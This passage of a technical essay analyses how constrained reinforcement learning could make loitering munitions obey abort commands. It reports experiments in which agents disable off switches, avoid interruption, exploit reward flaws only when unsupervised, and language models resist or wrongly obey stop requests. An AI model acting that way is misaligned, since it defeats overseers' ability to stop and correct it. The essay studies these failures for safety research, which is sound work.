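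The right controller gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the correct penalty for disobedience also rises tenfold, and a controller tuned for the old rewards reacts too weakly. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With the point robot and a limit of 25, learning then looked almost the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

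### Runs that averages conceal

Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged agent to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but in individual runs the agent swung between walking normally, which broke the height limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but failed the task. It often finished training at one of these extremes.

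The same averaging could mislead a weapons buyer. If ten training runs produce nine munitions that obey every abort command and one that obeys none, the mean disobedience rate is 10 per cent, the same as if all ten disobeyed one command in ten. A buyer receives a particular trained policy and needs the result for that policy.

The ReLOAD algorithm uses the optimistic updates described earlier for both the policy and the multiplier. With neural networks, this requires keeping a copy of the previous value network, which predicts future reward and cost. The algorithm evaluates the old and new networks on the same batch of experience. Simply reusing the gradient from the previous batch worked almost as well in a two-state problem but much worse in larger ones, because successive batches contained different situations.

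On the walker task, ReLOAD learned a kneeling walk that moved forward below the height limit, a compromise the plain method typically missed. It also learned a constrained version of the game Catch, in which a paddle may spend only a short time on the left side of the screen. The plain agent either stayed there too long and broke the limit or ignored the balls falling on that side. The ReLOAD agent waited on the right until the last moment, then crossed over and caught the ball.

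Moskovitz and colleagues then collected five control tasks that make ordinary methods oscillate, and compared ReLOAD with PID control, a fixed multiplier and other alternatives over eight runs each. ReLOAD scored highest on all five. The score is the reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, so a higher score means a better balance between reward and violations, but a policy can score highest and still exceed its limit.

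They also noticed that an established benchmark used extreme thresholds, which avoid oscillation, as an abort budget close to zero would.

### Two methods from 2026

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the multiplier using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from engineering. An observer estimates how noise and changes in the policy are disturbing the cost, and the multiplier compensates for the estimated disturbance. The controller also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the budget.

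For a munition that starts at 50 per cent disobedience, with a budget of 10 per cent and a tightening speed of 0.1 per update, the target would fall to 39 per cent after 10 updates, 26 per cent after 20 and about 12 per cent after 50. ADRC deliberately permits violations early in training to avoid the abrupt corrections that cause overshoot.

The multiplier follows a PID rule applied to the gap between the cost and the moving target, plus a term for the target's acceleration. Once the target reaches the budget, that term vanishes and leaves an ordinary PID rule, so any lasting advantage over PID must come from better gains. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the smallest safe observer gain, but it depends on bounds for how sharply the disturbance can vary, which someone training a camera-guided munition would not know. Their theorem on smaller estimation errors compares ADRC with the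 plain integral rule and does not cover PID.

On tasks from OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, the largest reported reductions were 74 per cent in the rate of violations, 89 per cent in their size and 67 per cent in average cost. Even if the 74 per cent reduction held in every comparison, a method that had violated its limit in one evaluation out of ten would still do so in about one out of 38.

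Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, start charging before the policy reaches its limit. They object that a Lagrangian method imposes no penalty on the safe side of the limit. This is true when training starts with a price of zero, but a multiplier that has already risen stays positive for some time after the cost comes down. Their replacement is a barrier. If g is the estimated cost minus the budget, the penalty is

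−(1/τ) log(−g) when g ≤ −1/τ²,

and beyond that point it continues as a straight line with slope τ. The barrier gets steeper as the policy approaches the limit, and the parameter τ sets how sharply.

Leaving aside the method's exploration bonus, the one-decision munition would settle at 5 per cent disobedience when τ is 20, below the permitted 10 per cent. It would lose 0.05 in reward, exactly the 1/τ that the paper's theorem allows. With τ at 100, it would settle at 9 per cent. For an armed force, staying below the permitted level of disobedience would be an advantage.

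The advantage disappears at small budgets. If the budget is 0.001 and τ is 20, even perfect obedience leaves a margin of only 0.001, and the barrier is linear at margins below 0.0025. It therefore acts as a fixed penalty of 20 per disobeyed command, which any attack worth more than 20 outweighs.

Yang and colleagues intend the exploration bonus to encourage behaviour within the limit, but the formula alone does not ensure this. Near the limit, the bonus favours actions with a large effect on the cost, and the formula uses the absolute value of that effect. An action that sharply raises the expected cost therefore earns as much bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount.

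They report stable training and markedly fewer violations. They also claim to prove that total violations are always lower than with Lagrangian methods, and that the gap grows without limit. If only genuine violations count, this cannot hold for every problem, because both totals are zero when the budget is loose enough for every policy to meet.

### Safety throughout learning

All of these methods tolerate some violations during training. A stricter approach, usually called safe exploration, lets an agent try a new policy only if a pessimistic estimate of its cost is within budget. The agent starts from a policy known to be safe, builds a statistical model from its experience, and widens the range of permitted behaviour as uncertainty shrinks. Such methods can guarantee with, say, 95 per cent probability that every policy in a training run will stay within budget.

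The guarantee holds only if the starting policy is safe, the uncertainty estimates are valid for every update in the run, and the environment continues to behave as the model assumes. The first condition is easy to meet for a munition, which can start by obeying every command. The second is hard to justify for a neural network that reads camera images. The third fails if an enemy introduces a new kind of jamming.

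The 95 per cent also refers to training runs, not sorties. In 95 runs out of 100, every policy would have an expected cost within budget, but each could still disobey some commands.

Caution also slows learning, as with the tiny updates that the backward-value method of Satija and colleagues permits.

### When violations in simulation matter

The best reply to the objection about violations during training is that they happen in simulation, where a munition can ignore 10,000 abort commands without harming anyone. Ray and colleagues say dangerous exploration is "usually not concerning" when all training takes place in simulation. The reply is even stronger for a weapon than for a household robot, since no sensible developer would teach abort compliance by letting live munitions ignore commands. Violations by earlier policies hardly matter if the final policy is sound.

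The reply's first assumption is that the developer deploys a sound policy. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training and pick one to deploy, and even an oscillating run may contain excellent ones. For instance, the one-decision munition obeyed every command for 99 updates in a row, so a developer could test the checkpoints and choose one from that stretch.

Choosing the best of many test results is risky, however. Suppose that 100 checkpoints all disobey 1 per cent of abort commands, and the developer tests each on 200 simulated aborts. About 13 of them will show no violations by luck, and the developer will probably choose one of those. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new sorties would correct the estimate of its violation rate. But selection can't help if the run never produced a policy that both performs the task and obeys the constraint. In the walker's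 case, a developer needed the kneeling walk, because the alternatives were walking too tall and lying down.

The objection also applies if the weapon continues to learn in the field, where its violations are real and each update creates a policy that nobody has tested. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms without a stored memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Lagrangian training could also keep cycling. Freezing the policy before deployment avoids these problems, but the weapon then cannot adapt to new conditions until its developers retrain and retest it.

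The hardest condition to meet is that simulated aborts resemble real ones. Ray and colleagues expected interactions between people and AI systems to be particularly difficult to simulate, and an abort command is such an interaction. A simulator might send clean commands at random times, while a real operator might hesitate, send a command twice, cancel it and resend it, or reach the munition through a link that drops half the message.

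Suppose a trained policy disobeys 0.1 per cent of clear commands and 30 per cent of garbled ones. If 1 per cent of the simulated commands are garbled, the measured disobedience rate is 0.4 per cent. If jamming garbles 20 per cent of commands in the field, the same policy disobeys about 6 per cent of all commands there. The field rate would be 15 times higher even if training had converged perfectly and the simulator's count were exact.

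Safety Gym cannot show how large such gaps are in practice, because Ray and colleagues drew the training and evaluation layouts from the same random process. They suggested future experiments that would move a trained agent to an environment with different safety requirements, or to a new task with the same requirements.

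## Experiments with agents that can avoid being stopped

Researchers have studied orders to stop outside Safety Gym, mostly in gridworlds, which are small boards where an agent moves one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced one that several later experiments reuse.

### The off-switch gridworld

The agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. Its path runs through a corridor with an interruption tile. Half the time, the tile holds the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button elsewhere on the board disables the tile.

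According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if the tile lets the agent through, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. An agent stopped by the tile scores −100, so the direct route averages −29. Pressing the button therefore raises the average score by 67 points. The agent cannot refuse an interruption once it happens, so this gridworld tests only whether the agent avoids being interrupted, as the munition does by hiding behind a ridge.

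Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. They scored safety with a separate function, hidden from the agent, that counts only episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores 42 on this measure, compared with 38 for the alternative.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained two standard algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button that disabled the interruption tile. Rainbow, which builds on the older Q-learning algorithm, did not. Rainbow's result depended on the code making it learn from the move that actually happened, rather than the one it had proposed, when the tile overrode a move.

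### Why some algorithms ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong had predicted this difference in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They describe a robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, outdoor work is worth only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

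In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, which might stop all motion. Q-learning and a similar algorithm, Sarsa, both keep a table Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after action a in state s. After each step they move the entry towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

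If an interruption forces the robot to turn back at state s′, Sarsa's target includes the low value of turning back, so the robot learns to avoid s′. Q-learning is indifferent to the interruption because its target uses the value of the best action at s′, even if the interruption prevented the robot from taking it. Sarsa also becomes indifferent if its target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the imposed action.

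These results describe the limit of endless training. They assume a finite number of states and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions that always succeeded could prevent this exploration, so in the proof some interruptions fail. One permitted schedule makes an interruption succeed with probability 1 − c/log t at step t. With c at 1, about 7 per cent of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c reduces the failures but slows exploration. A developer who freezes the policy after training can avoid the problem by training without interruptions and then adding the override.

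Q-learning's indifference to interruption would not carry over to a CMDP for abort compliance, because nothing overrides the munition and the policy itself has to turn it away. An abort command would still lower the expected reward, so Q-learning would learn to take the route behind the ridge. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which include CPO, can easily be made indifferent.

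*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested four algorithms on the off-switch gridworld, with 15 runs each. Q-learning and a modified Sarsa did not press the button that disables the off switch, although some modified-Sarsa runs fluctuated between strategies. Ordinary Sarsa pressed it, and so did an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their total reward. Indifference to the off switch had a drawback in another gridworld, where drinking whisky makes the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa also ignored this effect and drank the whisky.

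They also built a task in which a supervisor simulates the agent's policy and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy learned to do the task properly in simulation but exploit the flaw in the real task. The agent could tell simulation from reality because they were different states.

### The Corrigibility Transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts from the dilemma that penalising an agent for refusing shutdown gives it an incentive to press the button that prevents shutdown requests, while rewarding it for accepting gives it an incentive to trigger them on purpose.

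The proposed solution first lets the agent refuse at no cost, which removes any reason to spend steps on the button. The agent then predicts how much reward each move would bring if it refused all requests. It receives that prediction as its reward even when it accepts, plus a bonus δ for accepting:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ × (1 if the agent accepts, otherwise 0).

With the scores from the off-switch gridworld, an agent that accepts earns 42 + δ if it goes direct and 38 + δ if it presses the button. The discount factor for this new reward is zero, because the prediction already includes later rewards.

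#### Accepting shutdown

Hudson's first task has two interruption tiles, each of which shuts the agent down with 90 per cent probability. One represents an authorised operator and the other an unauthorised channel. Each tile has a button that disables it, and the agent can also refuse the authorised request. The goal is worth 32, and the discount factor is 0.95. The agent should disable the unauthorised tile and accept shutdown from the authorised one.

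Hudson compared the transformation (δ = 8) with four alternatives: an ordinary agent, an agent given a bonus of 2 for each accepted shutdown, an agent given a bonus of 128, and an agent whose code made refusal impossible. The table gives percentages of 64 training runs, first with both tiles active and then with only the authorised tile active.

| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the authorised tile |
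|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 / 8 | 78 / 86 | 11 / 0 |
| Bonus of 2 | 6 / 8 | 78 / 84 | 11 / 0 |
| Bonus of 128 | 9 / 9 | 75 / 83 | 11 / 0 |
| Unable to refuse | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 63 / 80 |
| Transformation | 89 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

Since the tile sends a request only 90 per cent of the time, the transformed agents accepted almost every request they could have received.

The larger bonus had almost no effect, even though it was four times the value of the goal, probably because the agents rarely found it while exploring. All the agents began with 512 practice episodes that contained only refusals, and they received the bonus only if they accepted shutdown just as a request came in. The transformation's bonus was much smaller, but agents received it for every move that accepted shutdown, whether or not a request came.

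Even if the agent discovered a bonus for complying during training, the size of the bonus would be hard to set. Let V be the value of the remaining route when the agent steps onto the tile. If the bonus is below V, refusing earns more. If it is more than about 12 per cent above V, an agent that crosses the tile without a request to stop gains by stepping back and trying the tile again. V also rises as the agent nears the goal, just as the value of an attack rises when a munition approaches its target.

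A CMDP would penalise refusals instead. Lagrangian training would probably not have the exploration problem, because these agents refused most of the time and would have incurred the penalty often. But once the penalty had eliminated refusals, the agents would have the same incentives as those that were unable to refuse, most of which learned to disable the tile. This is the most direct experimental evidence that penalising disobedience alone can produce avoidance.

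#### Accepting a new goal

In Hudson's second task, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each fruit it picks. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggers an update that replaces the agent's policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. The bonuses for accepting were 1 and 64, and δ was 2. Hudson trained each version 32 times and tested it on 1,024 random boards per run, at three densities of fruit.

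| Agent | Accepted updates, 60% of cells with fruit | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Bonus of 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Bonus of 64 | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| Unable to refuse | 30% | 48% | 65% |
| Transformation | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Again, the agents that could not refuse learned avoidance. On the densest boards they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary agents, so they seldom triggered an update.

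This time the large bonus almost matched the transformation on the densest boards, but its success fell as fruit became scarcer. Hudson attributes this to the sparsity of the reward signal. Some of these agents also passed up a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one, so the bonus had begun to make them seek updates. The two tasks suggest that a large bonus for obedience has little effect unless the agent encounters it often in training, which is a problem for abort commands that come in 2 per cent of sorties.

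The transformation discourages avoidance only if avoidance makes the agent do worse at its task, and this gap matters for munitions. The route behind the ridge succeeded as often as the open one, so the transformed reward would be the same for both. If hiding also improved the chance of a hit, the transformed reward would be higher for hiding.

### Shutdown requests to language models

Newer experiments test whether language models comply with requests to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of computer work and tested how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, non-compliance averaged 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent on the three collections of tasks. The open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any one collection, at 11.7 per cent. Earlier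 evaluations, including several from 2025, also examined shutdown resistance, but Biyani and colleagues caution that results from a few scenarios may not generalise.

In separate runs without the signature check, Qwen's rate on that collection was 47.5 per cent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 was 23 per cent instead of zero. The models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were often the easiest to stop with a fake one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests planted in files and query results, while Qwen stopped for none. An armed force that selected a munition for abort compliance alone could end up with one that the enemy can also stop. The munition's radio receiver could check signatures before passing a command to the policy, but in recorded developer sessions with language models, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed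 that the request was genuine.

Hudson also tried the transformation on language models, as a written instruction. The share that disabled a monitor able to shut them down fell from 73 to 1 per cent. However, the instruction told them not to disable the monitor, so this result may show little more than that the models follow instructions.

None of these rates can be used to estimate how often a weapon would ignore an abort command. A language model receives a request to stop as text, and in one collection the most common reason models gave for continuing was that the request looked suspicious. A munition's network would receive only the abort flag, and training on sorties would determine its response. Some models continued because they had nearly finished, which resembles a munition ignoring a late abort command, but non-compliance rose towards the end of sessions in one collection and fell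 in another.

An agent can also score well on safety by accident. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the off-switch gridworld without training them on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 on the hidden safety measure, close to the 42 points for the direct route. In its reasoning, it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

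### The missing experiment

None of the studies cited here trains a CMDP agent to obey an order to stop. The gridworld suite covers constraints and orders to stop in separate tasks. In the constraint task, an agent crosses an island and receives a signal that measures its distance from the water. A2C and Rainbow, which cannot use this signal, each stepped into the water more than 100 times.

A suitable experiment could adapt the off-switch gridworld so that the agent can refuse to stop. Suppose the operator wants to stop the agent in half of all episodes, pressing the button blocks the request, and obeying ends the episode with a score of 0. The agent then has three main strategies.

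| Strategy | Average score | Cost if only refusals count | Cost if every unheeded stop order counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go direct and refuse | 42 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Press the button | 38 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Go direct and obey | 21 | 0 | 0 |

When the budget is 0.05 and only refusals incur a cost, the best policy presses the button that blocks abort orders in 90 per cent of episodes. In the rest, it takes the direct route and refuses orders. This policy scores 38.4 and stays within budget, but never obeys an order. If blocked orders also incur a cost, the best policy obeys nine orders out of ten and scores 23.1. The penalty needed to deter disobedience rises from 8 to 42.

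This arithmetic shows which policies are best, but not which ones training would find. Researchers would train Lagrangian and CPO agents under both costs, with stop orders in 50 per cent of episodes and then in 2 per cent. They would test the final policy from each run separately by forcing stop orders at random steps, even after the agent had pressed the button, and counting how often it carried on to the goal. They would also repeat each test episode without the order to identify agents that had stopped for some other reason.

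A final test would give the agent a route around the interruption tile that it did not have in training. Hudson concedes that in a simple gridworld a designer could penalise both refusing and pressing the button, but neither penalty would cover the new route.

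## Methods that aim at a guarantee in every episode

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits average cost, so a munition can stay within that limit and still ignore every command to abort a strike on a missile launcher. Several other methods aim for stronger guarantees. The weakest limits the cost of the worst few per cent of sorties, and the strongest blocks the forbidden action during flight.

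### Limits on the worst sorties

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst sorties. At a level α of 0.95, it is the average over the worst 5 per cent:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

Here C is the cost of a sortie, and the best ν is the cost at which the worst 5 per cent of sorties begin. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of CVaR limits in constrained reinforcement learning to work from 2017, and notes that Lagrangian training can handle them.

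If the cost is 1 for a sortie with a violation and 0 otherwise, CVaR adds almost nothing to a limit on average cost. When violations occur in a share p of sorties, and p is below 5 per cent, the worst 5 per cent of sorties includes every violation, so CVaR is p/0.05. A CVaR limit of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to an average budget of 0.005. In the earlier example, where launchers account for 2 per cent of abort commands, the best policy under this limit still ignores a quarter of the launcher aborts.

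CVaR is more useful when violations differ in severity. Suppose a slow turn has a cost of 1 and a strike after an abort command has a cost of 100. One policy turns slowly in 10 per cent of sorties, and another strikes after an abort command in 0.1 per cent. Both have an average cost of 0.1, but over the worst 1 per cent of sorties the first averages 1 and the second averages 10.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires use a related limit, E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ 0, where b is the budget. The excess over b can't be negative, so an average excess of zero means that no episode ever exceeds the budget. On paper, then, this is already a promise about every episode. Their simulated car, driving to goals with a budget of 25, did not quite keep it:

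| Limit used in training | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost, many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Mean cost, this budget only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess cost, this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Limiting the excess reduced overruns by about three quarters for the policy trained on many budgets, and lost only 2 per cent of the reward. Training for one budget left about one episode in 140 over the limit, but lost 18 per cent of the reward. Some of the remaining overruns may come from a small tolerance that Moghimi and Ávila Pires added to avoid the problems of a zero budget.

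### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

P(no violation at any step) ≥ 1 − ε.

Engineers have often enforced it by dividing ε among the steps. With ε at 0.001 and 300 steps, each step gets a limit of one in 300,000, which is stricter than necessary. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* avoids the division by tracking the first violation. One added variable, ξ, is 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on. A second, ψ, is the drop in ξ from one step to the next, so it equals 1 only at the step of the first violation. Therefore

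E[ Σₜ ψₜ ] = P(at least one violation),

and the chance constraint becomes an ordinary CMDP constraint with ψ as its cost.

This is the per-episode indicator that the earlier examples used, so for abort commands a chance constraint gives no stronger guarantee than those budgets did. With ε at 0.001, the weapon may disobey an abort command in one sortie in a thousand.

The 2026 version's one advantage is that it applies the limit to each starting state separately, with a separate multiplier for each. If the operator chooses a launcher as the target before take-off, a limit of 5 per cent allows the munition to ignore only 5 per cent of aborts on launchers, whereas the average budget allowed it to ignore all of them. This does not help when a loitering munition finds its target after launch, because sorties against launchers and trucks then start in the same state.

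Another problem with the formulation is that ψ stays at zero after the first violation, whatever happens next, so the best policy ignores the constraint for the rest of the episode. In the paper's experiment, a simulated vehicle had to drive around a rectangular obstacle to its goal. Once it touched the obstacle, it took the route that scored best on its objective, regardless of the constraint. Likewise, if a munition missed its abort deadline by a tenth of a second, the best policy would be to complete the strike. The designer would need a separate constraint on strikes after an abort command.

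The experiment allowed the vehicle to hit the obstacle in up to 10 per cent of runs. The researchers tested the policy from 185 starting points, with 500 runs from each. The policy met the limit from 168 of them. It hit the obstacle in 10 to 20 per cent of runs from another 11, and in 20 to 71 per cent from the other 6. The researchers attribute the failures to approximation errors and too few training samples. The vehicle's state had just two coordinates, far fewer than a munition's.

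The paper also claims that training converges to a single deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the limit. Its proof assumes that the violation rates of successive policies converge. They don't in the one-decision munition, because the best policy switches between full disobedience and full obedience whenever the penalty weight crosses 1.

### A remaining budget that the policy can see

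*Sauté RL* (the name is short for "safety augmented") aims to keep the total cost within budget with probability one. It adds the remaining budget z to the state. At the start z equals the full budget d, and after each step

z ← (z − c) / γ,

where c is the cost of that step and γ the discount factor for costs. While z is at least zero, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty n at every step instead. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy, because no separate constraint or multiplier remains.

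A policy sometimes needs to see z, the remaining budget. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), describes a robot with two routes through a hazardous area. Each route is within budget, but the routes cross, and a robot that switches routes at the crossing exceeds the budget. At the crossing, the robot can tell which way it came only from its remaining budget.

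The theorem assumes bounded rewards and mild continuity conditions. It shows that as n grows, the optimal value approaches that of a problem with an infinite penalty, though training has to use a finite n. In the infinite-penalty problem, any policy with a finite score stays within the budget with probability one.

#### What happens with zero tolerance

Suppose d is 0 and each disobeyed abort command costs 1. As long as the munition obeys, z stays at 0. The first disobeyed command sets z to −1/γ, and z then stays negative, because later costs only lower it and dividing by γ only magnifies it. The reward depends only on whether z is negative, so with zero tolerance *Sauté RL* reduces to a flag for "already violated" plus a large penalty. Before the first violation, z is constant and gives the policy no information.

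With a zero budget, a finite n, like any fixed penalty, may make missed deadlines rare without eliminating them. If n is infinite and one command in a thousand arrives too late for any munition to obey, every policy has an expected score of minus infinity, so training cannot favor good policies over bad ones.

As written, the formula imposes the penalty on the step after the violation, but a strike destroys the munition and ends the episode, so there is no next step. The designer has to either check the updated budget before granting the reward for the strike or add a final step after the explosion.

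Discounting matters again when the budget is positive. With d at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, an unspent budget grows by about 1 per cent per step and passes 1 at step 299. From then on, the munition can disobey a command and keep z above zero. At ten steps per second, the protection would lapse half a minute into the flight, even though the discounted cost would still stay within budget with probability one, as guaranteed.

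#### Criticisms

Moghimi and Ávila Pires object to the discounted update because it spreads the tracked budget over a much wider range of values that the agent has to learn to handle. A budget of 25 that goes unspent for 300 steps becomes about 510. Their method did substantially worse with a discounted tracker than with an undiscounted one.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, replace the infinite penalty with one that rises at a bounded rate, because their proofs about learning speed need bounded rewards. However, they aim to satisfy the constraint on long-run average, and their tracker lets earlier good behaviour offset a later violation. An armed force that wants every abort command obeyed would not want this offsetting.

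*ProSh* (2025) gives an example in which the best policy under an average budget of 0.5 chooses between two actions with equal probability. A method that tracks the budget can't find that policy, because one of the possible paths exceeds the budget. Losing the policy may matter for household robots, but for abort commands the method is meant to rule out such paths.

In their follow-up, Sootla and colleagues try to reduce violations during training by starting with a strict budget and gradually relaxing it to the intended one. This approach can't be used when the intended budget is zero, because no budget is stricter. They also concede that an agent learning by trial and error, without a model of its environment, can hardly avoid violations completely.

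### A separate price for every state

A state-wise constraint requires safety from every starting state, rather than on average over them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

F(x) = Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every starting state x,

where c is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Each state then needs its own Lagrange multiplier λ(x), and a neural network learns to predict them. In the example with three targets, the multiplier has to exceed 1 for trucks, 5 for howitzers and 20 for launchers. A single multiplier above 20 would also produce obedience there, but Zhang and colleagues argue that in practice a uniform price tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and leave it unsafe in dangerous ones.

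A network of multipliers oscillates even more readily than a single one. When training raises the price in one state, it also changes the price in similar states, some of which were already correct. As the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and the network can forget the prices of dangerous ones it no longer sees. Zhang and colleagues add a squared penalty to damp the cycle and train the network to match a calculated target,

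λ(x) → max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. F is never negative, so with zero tolerance this target can never be below the current price.

The experiments used a relaxed limit of F(x) ≤ 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. If a munition has just received an abort command and its deadline is 30 steps away, a missed deadline counts for 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The relaxed limit therefore lets it miss up to about 13.5 per cent of such deadlines. This is much better than ignoring every launcher abort, but the limit still applies to an average, now taken separately for each state.

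The method's convergence proof assumes that the violation measure is a continuous and convex function of the policy. A deadline breaks both assumptions, because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the delay passes K steps. The method still achieved the best overall balance of reward and cost among the methods compared, over eight simulated tasks with five runs each.

In a task with obstacles, the learned penalty just outside an obstacle rose with the robot's speed, because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. For a diving munition, a well-trained network would similarly learn high penalties for states where the munition barely has time to turn away. Engineers can also calculate those states directly.

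### The states from which break-off is possible

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis calculates which states make failure unavoidable. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, define a function h(s) that is positive in failure states and zero elsewhere. The value of a state is then

V(s) = max over disturbances, min over controls, max over time of h.

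V(s) is the worst failure that occurs when the munition steers as well as possible against the worst wind within the assumed limits. If V(s) is zero, the munition can avoid failure however the wind varies within those limits.

An abort fails if the munition is armed and within lethal range of the target after the command, or has not broken off by the deadline. The break-off set B contains every state s for which V(s) = 0 if the command arrives at that moment. A munition can still abort from any state in B, but no policy can guarantee an abort from a state outside it.

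Classical methods calculate V on a grid, and engineers have used them in practice only on systems with up to about six dimensions. With 100 values per dimension, six dimensions need 10¹² grid points. A full description of a rigid aircraft has twelve dimensions (position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation) and would need 10²⁴. Learned approximations have handled camera images and lidar readings with more than 100 dimensions, but Ganai and colleagues stress the need to check that the approximation preserves the guarantee. Many studies of these approximations also assumed no disturbances.

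The abort problem may be much smaller than the targeting problem. Whether a munition can turn away in time depends on its distance, speed, dive angle and turning ability, not on what the target is. Engineers could therefore calculate a cautious version of B from a few flight variables, even though the targeting policy is far too complicated to analyse.

If the designer tolerates some cost, the set also depends on the remaining budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore adds the budget to the state and works out which combinations of state and budget are still feasible.

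#### The cut-off

Suppose that an abort command takes 2 seconds to reach the munition and that turning away takes 3 seconds (both numbers are invented). No munition with these delays can obey a command sent less than 5 seconds before impact. At the Switchblade 300's dash speed of 100 mph, those 5 seconds cover about the last 220 metres.

Any guarantee must state this cut-off. An accurate one would read: "If the operator sends an abort command at least 5 seconds before impact, and it arrives within 2 seconds, the munition will break off." This design would fail the US Army's wave-off requirement, which is set at four seconds before impact, unless the manufacturer cut a second from the link delay or the manoeuvre.

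The operator also needs time to react. If an operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice a pedestrian and press the button, the abort can protect only a pedestrian who comes into view at least 6.5 seconds before impact.

Disarming the warhead could provide a second line of defence. If disarming takes 0.2 seconds after the command arrives, the cut-off for it is 2.2 seconds before impact. The airframe would still hit the ground at speed, but the warhead wouldn't explode. A weapon with both options needs separate guarantees for turning away and for disarming.

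#### When the link fails

A munition can't obey an abort command it doesn't receive, so the designer has to choose what it does when it loses contact. One option is for the ground station to send a constant stream of "link working" messages and for the munition to break off its attack if it receives none for one second.

This default also covers a lost abort command, but it makes the cut-off earlier. The last working message may arrive 2 seconds after the operator sent the lost command. The munition then waits 1 more second and needs 3 seconds to turn away, so the operator must send the command at least 6 seconds before impact, instead of 5.

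It also removes the advantage of flying behind the ridge, because a munition that lost contact with its operator there would immediately break off its attack and receive no reward.

This guarantee means losing some attacks. If the link drops for more than a second in one attack out of ten, the average reward in the ridge example falls from 0.80 to 0.72, even when the operator never wants to abort. If an enemy can jam every link, it could fall to zero. A munition with spare fuel could climb and wait for the link to return instead of giving up, but a small missile may not have that choice.

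The opposite default is to complete the attack if the link fails. This keeps the weapon useful under jamming, but the guarantee then holds only while the link works. A commander could choose the default before each launch, for example breaking off near a town and continuing against a warship at sea. Any statement of the guarantee is incomplete without the default.

### Shields

A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces forbidden actions while the weapon is operating. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. If the policy chooses an action that is not on the list, the system takes a permitted one instead.

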